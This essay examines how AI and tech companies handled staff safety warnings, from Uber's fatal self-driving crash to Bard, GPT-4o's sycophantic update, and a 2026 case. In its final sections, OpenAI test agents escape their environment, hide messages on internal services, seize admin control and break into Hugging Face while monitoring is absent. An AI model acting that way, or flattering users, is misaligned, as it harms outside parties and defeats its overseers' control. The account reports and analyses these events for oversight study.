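In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also blamed the unit for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a failure to plan for people losing concentration while watching a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's light oversight as further contributing factors.

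The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no experience in safety management. In autumn 2017 the unit cut the number of operators per car from two to one so that it could run more cars, and the remaining operator had to log events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. Even so, the unit caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018 and fired nine of them, so managers had evidence of the problem before Miller wrote to them.

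The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. When it finally registered an imminent collision, it suppressed braking for a second, a delay that engineers had built in to avoid false alarms and give the operator time to take over. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on, and the car avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17.

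Miller was right about the operators' behaviour and the neglected evidence. He may have been wrong that training was part of the problem, because the NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge as factors. His remedies would probably still have helped. The investigators described the second operator as a lost layer of protection. If Uber had cut its test cars by the full 85% at every site, Tempe would have had about six instead of 40, and the chance of a fatal collision that week would have fallen roughly in proportion.

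The evidence about what the leaders stood to lose comes from Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal documents. Dara Khosrowshahi had become Uber's chief executive in 2017, and the unit's leaders feared he would close it. Directors there earned about $1m a year. People close to Meyhofer said the leaders didn't want to be remembered for leading a famous project to failure. The leaders planned to take Khosrowshahi on a demonstration ride around April 2018.

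In November 2017, a member of Uber's product team proposed a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a big demonstration at the end of 2018. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. Some employees, who were not named, inferred from the timing that the two were connected. The engineers' email gave a safety reason, saying that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers and that the operator ought to take over.

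Agency theory fits this case better than self-justification. Meyhofer had inherited the project from Levandowski in 2017, although the switch to a single operator happened while he was in charge. He and his deputies knew more about the cars than Khosrowshahi did, and they would have lost their jobs and reputations if Uber had closed the unit. Participants in Harrison and Harrell's experiment tended to continue failing projects under similar conditions.

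Other explanations also have support. Morris (2018) reports in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that Uber's cars had failed more often than its competitors' for more than a year before the crash, so the company was trying to catch up. ABC15 carried a New York Times report that Uber's leaders left a meeting days before the crash convinced that the company had to press ahead with self-driving cars. One engineer blamed disorganisation, telling Business Insider that teams often didn't know which features other teams had disabled.

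Uber's leaders accepted part of the criticism. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* reports that Khosrowshahi said those words at a staff meeting, but also said the earlier article was not a true reflection of the unit. Meyhofer said reporters had taken former employees out of context. When testing resumed in December 2018, each car had two operators and a camera that raised an alarm if the driver looked away. Uber had also set up a separate safety department, and any employee in the unit could ask for tests to stop. These changes resemble what Miller had asked for.

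### Google's Bard, 2023

Bard was Google's answer to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. Google had built a similar system, Meena, in 2020 but kept it from the public because it seemed too risky, according to three people quoted by the New York Times (reprinted in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*). After ChatGPT's success, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and began to accept more risk.

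Google asked employees to try Bard before its launch. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal, describes screenshots of their discussion, in which one employee called Bard "a pathological liar". One tester wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another that its scuba diving advice would probably kill or seriously injure someone. In February 2023 an employee called Bard worse than useless and asked Google not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

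In March, two reviewers on Google's Responsible Innovation team objected more formally, submitting a risk evaluation of Bard that recommended blocking its release. Jen Gennai, who led the team, then changed the document. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

Gennai gave a different account of the edits. She told the newspaper that because Bard was an experiment, it was not up to the reviewers whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed more risks. She told Bloomberg in a statement that she had passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who decided on a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

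Everyone agrees that Gennai edited the evaluation, but they disagree about whether she softened it. Comparing the two versions would help settle the matter, but the published accounts include neither. Even on Gennai's account, the procedure was weak, because if reviewers can list risks but not recommend a delay, leaders may never learn that the reviewers thought the product wasn't ready. Those leaders would not have ignored the most important part of the warning, because it would not have reached them. Google's leaders could, however, have seen the message that thousands of their employees had read.

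Pressure from the top is better documented than any particular leader's motives. In a recording that the New York Times reviewed, Gennai recalled a meeting at which Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told research and safety executives that AI was "the company priority" and that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was pushing hard to release Google's AI. In December 2022, Gennai had told her own team that a fairness score of 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch, though products still had to score 100% on child safety. Google's managers had noticed the risks and chosen which standards to relax, which could have been a sensible compromise or a poor one.

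Google said it released Bard only as a limited experiment because of its internal debates. Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president, testified in an antitrust trial that the company had not rushed. Work did speed up, however. Victor's *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* describes legal reviews that started and finished in a day, and features that took a week instead of a quarter. Fast reviews can still be good ones, and some employees told Bloomberg that Bard was safer than its rivals.

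None of this evidence links the decision to a personal stake of Pichai's or Gennai's, beyond the interest any executive has in the company doing well. Bard's release also doesn't fit the usual pattern of escalation, in which someone defends an earlier choice. Google had earlier chosen to hold chatbots back, and it reversed course when a competitor succeeded.

Microsoft's behaviour strengthens the case that competition drove these decisions. Its ethics staff had raised similar concerns, and it released its own chatbot about six weeks before Google did. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that worrying about things that could be fixed later was an "absolutely fatal error in this moment". Two companies with different leaders, facing the same rival, overrode similar advice within weeks of each other, which is hard to explain by one chief executive's pride.

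The episode may still have made later warnings less likely. Ethics staff told Bloomberg that managers had instructed them not to get in the way of the new AI tools, and that speaking up had become pointless.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o and Jan Leike's resignation, 2024

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could converse by voice, on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. That July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Three unnamed people said that some safety staff had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

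A member of the testing team, also unnamed, told the newspaper that the schedule had been tight but that a week was enough to complete the tests. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but recognised that the launch had been stressful for staff. When it published the results in August, it rated the model a medium risk overall, the highest rating its safety framework allowed for a release.

These complaints concern how OpenAI tested the model. In the Washington Post's account, nobody told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that GPT-4o would cause a particular harm, so there was no specific warning like Miller's. A deadline set before the results were in is still a bad sign, because testers then have to justify a delay. The date of Google's conference explains the hurry more simply than any wish of Altman's to protect an earlier decision.

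Jan Leike's objections are easier to verify because he made them publicly and under his own name. He had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems smarter than people and resigned in the week of the GPT-4o launch. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, and that his team had been struggling to get computing power.

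Altman accepted some of the criticism, replying that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do and that the company was committed to doing it. But Leike's statement was about years of decisions on money, staff and computing power, and he did not say that OpenAI should have held back a particular model. His statement is good evidence that a senior safety researcher lost an argument over priorities, but it does little to show why he lost.

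Altman's stake at the time is hard to determine. He had said that he held no shares in OpenAI, which would rule out the most obvious financial motive. He did have a reputation and a position to protect, and he had nearly lost the position six months earlier when the board briefly dismissed him, but neither concern explains why the tests took one week instead of two.

### The update that flattered users, 2025

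In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The main source is OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its admissions are somewhat credible because they embarrass the company, though OpenAI chose what to include.

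Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and gave a small number of users the new version to see whether they preferred it. Both sets of results looked good. Some experienced staff who talked to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on those impressions alone, and it released the update because users had liked the model. It later called this "the wrong call".

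Staff had discussed the general risk of a flattering model for some time, but none of the testers explicitly reported flattery in this version, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI's required pre-launch tests did not include one for excessive agreeableness. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes the missing test and the testers' unease as signs that OpenAI released the update too early.

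OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers more than it should have. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers, and it judged the trial by the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please users would therefore score well in the trial. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they didn't have this flaw.

The testers had only a hunch, so OpenAI could hardly estimate how much harm a delay would prevent. But a delay would probably have done little harm. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, so no customer was waiting for it, and a leader's wish to keep a public promise can't explain the launch. A few days would have been enough to ask the testers what felt wrong. OpenAI did not say in its account who made the decision or whether the testers' doubts reached Altman.

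OpenAI also changed course quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Someone escalating a commitment would have defended the update or tried to fix it without withdrawing it. Reversing the update was easy because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version, but the reversal could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

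OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. That would give testers' doubts more influence over the next release, if the people who decide are willing to delay it over concerns that can't be measured.

### The erotica mode, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" for erotic conversations. His public promise gave him a personal stake that he did not have in the earlier OpenAI episodes.

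The warnings about OpenAI's "Adult Mode" were also specific. The company's advisory council on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, and one member feared that OpenAI would create a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The company's age-estimation system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week, so at that rate the system would have given about 12 million of them access.

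Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had also opposed the mode. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, and Gizmodo quotes her calling the allegation "absolutely false". According to TechSpot, OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

The timing is consistent with either retaliation or coincidence. Beiermeister disputes the allegation against her on the record, while the reports that she opposed the mode come from unnamed sources. No published document connects her dismissal to that opposition. Even if there was no link, her dismissal might have discouraged colleagues who suspected one from raising concerns.

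OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic mode twice and in March 2026 shelved it indefinitely, after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company said it wanted to wait for long-term research. Altman's public promise may have kept the plan going for five months. Because several groups objected at once, it is hard to know whether the staff would have succeeded without the investors.

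### Meta's chatbot companions, 2024 to 2026

Meta offers chatbots that play characters on Instagram and its other services. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over the safety of children on its platforms. In January 2026, court filings in that case disclosed internal messages about these chatbots, and Reuters reported their contents. The messages date from early 2024, when staff were deciding what the characters could say and to whom.

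Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that offering adults romantic chatbots that played characters under 18 was neither advisable nor defensible. The company's global head of safety agreed. Both had the job of giving such warnings, and in Cuellar's experiments a warning seemed more relevant when it came from someone with that job.

According to an internal summary of a meeting that February, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed and preferred to present the policy in terms of choice and opposition to censorship. In March an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but managers in the AI group had refused, saying the decision was Zuckerberg's.

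The documents contain other people's descriptions of what Zuckerberg thought, and the material Reuters described included no messages written by him. Meta said the state had picked out misleading passages, and pointed to evidence in the same documents that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating under-age characters for romance. If so, he accepted the child safety head's central objection and rejected other restrictions. That would count as narrowing the project, though Meta still did not build the parental controls.

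In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistakes and removed them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its chatbot characters while it prepared a new version with parental controls, which staff had asked for about two years earlier.

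In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and imposed $375m in civil penalties. Meta said it would appeal, and the state's separate public nuisance claim went to a judge. The lawsuit mainly concerned sexual exploitation and other harms to children on Facebook and Instagram, so the verdict does not settle whether Zuckerberg considered the warnings about chatbots fairly.

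Zuckerberg could have stopped the product, since he controls a majority of Meta's votes. He also owns a large part of the company. But he has the same control and shares when he takes his staff's advice, so they can't by themselves explain why he sometimes rejects it. His stated preference for fewer restrictions on speech may be sincere.

Competition may also have mattered. Employees told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Zuckerberg had said he missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on chatbots. If the quotation is accurate, he was thinking about both rivals and his own past mistakes. Nickel and colleagues found that managers' past mistakes can affect how far they later escalate, and Zuckerberg seems to have thought his mistake was moving too slowly.

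### Where the evidence shows a personal stake

Uber provides the clearest evidence that leaders had something to lose from stopping and continued after a specific warning. But the accounts of their fears come largely from unnamed employees, the leaders with something to lose were the heads of one unit and not Uber's chief executive, and they had only five days to act on Miller's email. They had been running cars with one operator and hardly watching the videos for longer than that, which is more damaging than their silence that week.

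Zuckerberg's ownership and control of Meta are public record, but nothing published shows that they influenced how he judged the advice on chatbots. A sincere disagreement about how much to restrict speech, or fear of losing another market, would explain his decisions about as well.

Competition explains the release of Bard better than escalation of commitment does, and a deadline better explains the hurried tests of GPT-4o. Leike and OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how to divide scarce computing power, which could have happened even if none of them had a personal stake. The release of the 2025 update seems to have resulted from misplaced trust in user ratings.

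Altman's stake in the erotica mode was also on public record, and OpenAI dropped the plan. Leaders with a stake who gave way are as relevant to the theory as those who didn't, so counting only the launches that went ahead would be a mistake.

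## OpenAI in 2026: the testing warnings and the dismissed researchers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is an AI system that works through long tasks on its own.) Months earlier, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. In the autumn, the company dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the intrusion.

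The emails went to executives, but the first technical signs of trouble went to other people, and nothing published shows that any senior leader connected the two before the intrusion. The record is therefore more complicated than a story in which staff gave a warning, leaders ignored it and the feared harm followed.

Most of the dates up to July in this table come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

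| Date in 2026 | Event | Who is known to have known |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees email warnings about monitoring | Unnamed top executives |
| About 26 May | A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | A security alarm leads to a hacking test, which continues | On-call staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system | Incident responders and the leaders in charge of them |
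| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | OpenAI has not said who approved this |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | The public |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigates a new alarm, finds that its agents were responsible and says so publicly | OpenAI's leaders, Hugging Face, then the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | The public |
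| 29 September | The New York Times reveals the emails | The public |
| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal reports the dismissals | The public |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | The public |

### The emails to executives

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints the New York Times story. The two employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring the models well enough to judge how advanced they were or to keep them secure. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the two employees, OpenAI added no safeguards.

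The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, so this is better evidence than most of what is known about GPT-4o's hurried tests in 2024. The only sources for the claim that nothing changed afterwards are the employees, whom the newspaper did not name.

The employees' warning about a gap in testing was more specific than Jan Leike's complaint about priorities, but less specific than Robbie Miller's email at Uber, which listed damaged cars and asked for particular remedies. It is not known whether the employees also described what might happen because of the gap.

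The executives replied, so they had at least heard the warning. In the newspaper's paraphrase, their reply was about the schedule and did not address the complaint about monitoring. The full messages might address it, but nobody has published them.

Later events gave the complaint some support. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. It used this software on many training runs, but not on the tests that led to the intrusion. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. It is also unclear whether the two employees had asked for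 monitoring of these particular tests.

OpenAI disputes the broader account. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns, according to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese report on the same story. Pusateri also said that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and had slowed some AI development.

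AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that some employees had raised security concerns internally even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Those concerns were about the company's general security practices, not runaway agents. But if security had been a low priority since 2022, the executives' target release date in 2026 can't be the whole explanation.

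### Signs that did not reach the right people

In late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents meant to work separately were leaving messages for one another and that some had reached the internet. Neither should have been possible. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told or whether it asked for anything to stop.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. On-call staff traced the activity to a test of how well models could find and exploit software flaws. They also found that agents were using an internal service as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

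The outage on 4 July led to a more serious response. The next day, staff found that somebody had gained administrator control of the internal service. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to reach the internet and set up a new message board.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier, on 27 June. Those leaders therefore oversaw a software repair without knowing that the agents had learned to cooperate. The tests resumed two days later.

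The May team and the on-call staff failed to pass information on, but this doesn't look like the mum effect, because no published account describes them as afraid to speak. They may not have known whom to tell, or may have thought the matter too small. An alarm about hacking is also hard to interpret during a test of hacking, because the test is supposed to produce some of the behavior that sets it off. As in the laboratory study of feedback, ambiguous signs may have given people a reason to wait.

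The decision of 27 June fits poorly with escalation of commitment as Staw studied it. The test continued after bad news, but nothing suggests that the on-call staff had chosen the test or had anything to lose by stopping it.

OpenAI accepts part of the blame. Its blog post says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which admits a mistake. The full report, published the same day, says only that they "could have", which describes a missed opportunity. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* also points out this difference.

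In the blog post, OpenAI also admits to weaknesses in how it passed early signs up to people with more authority. The company promised clearer rules on when to do this, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this rule had applied to the 27 June alarm, the people on call would have needed a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop.

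### What executives are known to have decided

Apart from the reply to the emails, few of the important decisions are attributed to a named person. OpenAI deliberately switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for the tests to measure the most the models could do. That is a reasonable way to find out how dangerous a model is, but it makes close monitoring more important. The technical report does not identify who decided to run these tests without the monitoring software.

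The pressure to release models on time is also harder to connect to the intrusion than the newspaper's story might suggest. OpenAI says a research prototype it never intended to release was responsible for much of the activity. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. A deadline for one model doesn't by itself explain poor monitoring of another, though executives in a hurry to launch products may have made all testing more careless, including research tests.

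Outsiders have looked mainly at the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three researchers learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May sighting and the week before OpenAI identified its own agents as the culprits.

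Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting the investigators but criticise the terms. OpenAI chose the investigators and what they saw. They had too much material to read in the time, so they relied heavily on Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse it. They also had no access to the prototype, which ran 95% of the agents. These limits matter for understanding the agents, but even a longer investigation of the same kind would have revealed little about managers, because the three investigators were studying what the models did.

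OpenAI's technical report has a similar gap, because it covers technical lessons and leaves the company's handling of such incidents to a separate review. OpenAI (2026) had said in July that its Safety and Security Committee was supervising its review of the intrusion. The committee could therefore ask who received the employees' emails and what they did next, but if it has, it has not published the answer.

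### California's allegations

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes the strongest accusations against OpenAI as a whole. It alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, broke its own internal policies, and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The state makes these claims "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has not yet proved them.

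According to the complaint, in the weeks before the intrusion OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. These are different failures, because leaders can ignore only the signs that reach them, and OpenAI's own account mostly describes signs that did not reach its leaders. The state would need to show who received which signs before it could establish that any leader ignored them.

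The complaint also says OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is alarming, but hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what counted as losing control, which could range from visiting a forbidden website to attacking another company. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of the incidents and answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

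OpenAI denies that it has been evasive. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes OpenAI's statement to the broadcaster CNBC. The company said it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It accused California of singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer had found. In the quoted statement, OpenAI neither confirms nor disputes the figure of 80.

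OpenAI has a point about its competitors. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. This makes it less likely that the cause was peculiar to one company's leaders. It doesn't excuse OpenAI, which Sabin says failed to act on several warnings.

The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, impose civil penalties and make the company return money that people lost. The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants but no executive, so it may never require a finding about an individual's motives. But if the case continues, the state could obtain the emails and the records of who approved the restart on 7 July.

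### Whether a leader's stake played a part

The employees' warning reached executives with months left to act, whereas Uber's leaders had five days. The executives also had the power to pause work, since OpenAI shut down the research prototype and paused some of its training after the intrusion. But by then the intrusion was public and officials were asking questions, so that decision is poor evidence of how the same people would respond to an employee's email.

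It is much harder to say what any of them stood to lose. According to employees cited in 杨's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not deeply involved. This identifies who was usually responsible, but the published accounts do not say that Brockman or Stuckey received the emails or wrote the reply.

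Brockman co-founded OpenAI and presumably cares a great deal about its success, but that would be true whether he accepted a warning or rejected it. Connecting his stake in the company to this decision would require evidence that he made the decision and that his stake affected it. For example, he might have promised the release date publicly, or stood to lose money or authority from a delay. Nothing of the kind has been published about him, Stuckey or Altman.

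Brockman's later statements point to a different explanation. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* quotes his September blog post, in which he admitted this. An executive who thought the models incapable of such an attack would have seen little benefit in slower tests. In the opening worked example, the leader who underestimated p carried on even with nothing personal at stake. Someone defending a past decision might also have avoided such an admission, although it was easier to make once everyone knew about the intrusion.

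Even if OpenAI's executives honestly underestimated the models, they may have done so partly because they wanted to release them. In the experiments by Schultze and colleagues, people sincerely rated the evidence against an initial choice as weaker when they had made that choice themselves. The published evidence can't show whether the executives were biased in this way or made an ordinary mistake about a new technology, and similar incidents at other developers make an ordinary mistake plausible.

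Competition probably mattered as well. 杨 quotes Joshua Saxe, a security executive at another company, who said that OpenAI's security looked like what you would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating rivals than protecting its systems. Those priorities would explain hurried tests under almost any leader. So the emails are good evidence that executives put the schedule ahead of a staff warning, but they don't show whether anyone did so to protect a personal stake.

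### The three dismissals

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation of the intrusion, and Balesni also worked on it. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and had coined the term "pacing", later used in a petition for slower AI development. When the dismissals became public on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

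A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI. In it, they deny wrongdoing and defend themselves one by one. The table combines the letter with what each of them wrote on X.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
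| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the accident within minutes |

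The three also say they did not leak information about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which had published an article about it on 1 September. Korbak says he received his explanation only verbally, without details of what he had said or when. Balesni called the reasons a pretext and believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI rejects this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each had broken the policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also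 gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continuing to work with outside evaluators.

Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no examples. It may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and a company that tests dangerous models needs to protect its secrets. The researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct well. Wang confirms that she opened the executive's message, which is part of the case against her, but says it was an accident.

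OpenAI and the researchers mainly disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers say the investigation had no precedent and the company was writing its policies as it went along. A reader with access to the policies in force that summer could check this fairly easily. The case for a pretext would be stronger if other employees had shared similar material with METR and kept their jobs, and weaker if OpenAI had dismissed people in other departments for the same conduct.

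The dismissals became public two days after the New York Times revealed the emails, but nothing published identifies any of the three as one of the employees who wrote them. The letter also does not say that executives overrode a particular warning from Balesni, Korbak or Wang. The case is therefore limited evidence on whether leaders discount bad news, and is more relevant to whether staff will keep reporting it.

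The letter gives a favourable account of the company before October. It says that its signatories could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that OpenAI encouraged them to consult outside experts. The two employees who emailed executives about testing seem to have had a different experience. Both accounts could be accurate, since people can be free to raise concerns that nobody then acts on.

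### How to tell whether staff have gone quiet

The researchers fear a chilling effect, in which punishing a few people makes others afraid to speak. An employee deciding whether to report a danger doesn't know why the three lost their jobs. If the rules are unclear, the safest course is to avoid anything that resembles what they did, including legitimate conversations with outside evaluators. As with Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal, the dismissals could have this effect even if the company had sound reasons for them.

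That would be consistent with Park and Keil's experiment on silence at work. But the letter gives only its writers' impression of their former colleagues. In its memo, OpenAI denies that people lose their jobs for raising concerns, but this describes the company's policy and isn't evidence of how staff feel. No one has published a measurement of whether employees became less willing to speak up.

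The simplest test would be an anonymous survey. OpenAI could ask staff whether they would report a serious danger and compare the answers with any collected before October. The survey would have to ask separately about reporting a concern internally and sharing documents with outsiders. If staff had only become more careful with confidential documents, OpenAI could reasonably count that as a success. If they had also become less willing to tell their own managers about a dangerous test, the researchers would be right.

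Counting the reports that staff make would be better than asking whether they intend to report, but a fall in the count could mean either that staff had become less willing to speak up or that there was less to report. OpenAI's new automatic alerts could help distinguish the two because they don't depend on staff speaking up. Suppose that in one quarter the monitors raise 100 serious alerts and staff report 40 concerns about the same kinds of behaviour. If the next quarter brings 50 alerts and 20 reports, the models have probably improved. If it brings 100 alerts and 20 reports, staff have probably become less willing to speak up, unless they now rely on the monitors to catch such behaviour.

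OpenAI could separate the effect of the dismissals from other changes by comparing reports across teams. People who worked with METR or on monitoring models' reasoning have more reason to identify with the three researchers than people who work on billing, for example. A sharp drop in reports from the first group alone would suggest that the dismissals were responsible. The comparison would need records that only OpenAI has, and the people reading them would have to protect the identities of those who reported. An outside evaluator could make the comparison if employees were still willing to talk to one.

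## Cases in which AI developers slowed or stopped after staff concerns

Ignored warnings tend to become public after something goes wrong, when investigators, lawyers and journalists look for them. There is usually no accident to investigate if a leader acts on a warning, and there is none if the warning was a false alarm, even one the leader ignored. Cases like Titan and Uber's test car would therefore dominate the public record even if leaders listened most of the time.

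The table shows two invented companies. At both, one warning in 20 is correct, and a disaster follows each correct warning unless the company acts on it.

| | Large, attentive company | Small, careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from staff | 1,000 | 125 |
| Warnings that leaders acted on | 900 | 25 |
| Warnings that leaders ignored | 100 | 100 |
| Disasters after an ignored warning | 5 | 5 |
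| Share of warnings ignored | 10% | 80% |

Suppose two companies each had five disasters, all after ignored warnings, but one company ignored a tenth of all the warnings it received and the other ignored four-fifths. A researcher who studied only the disasters could not detect that difference. To estimate those shares, the researcher would need a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were known.

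The known cases in which a developer stopped are also a biased sample, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish and want to appear careful.

### Anthropic's stops in early 2026

Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, after its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests. The paper also describes earlier stops, which might have stayed little known if Anthropic had had no incidents to explain.

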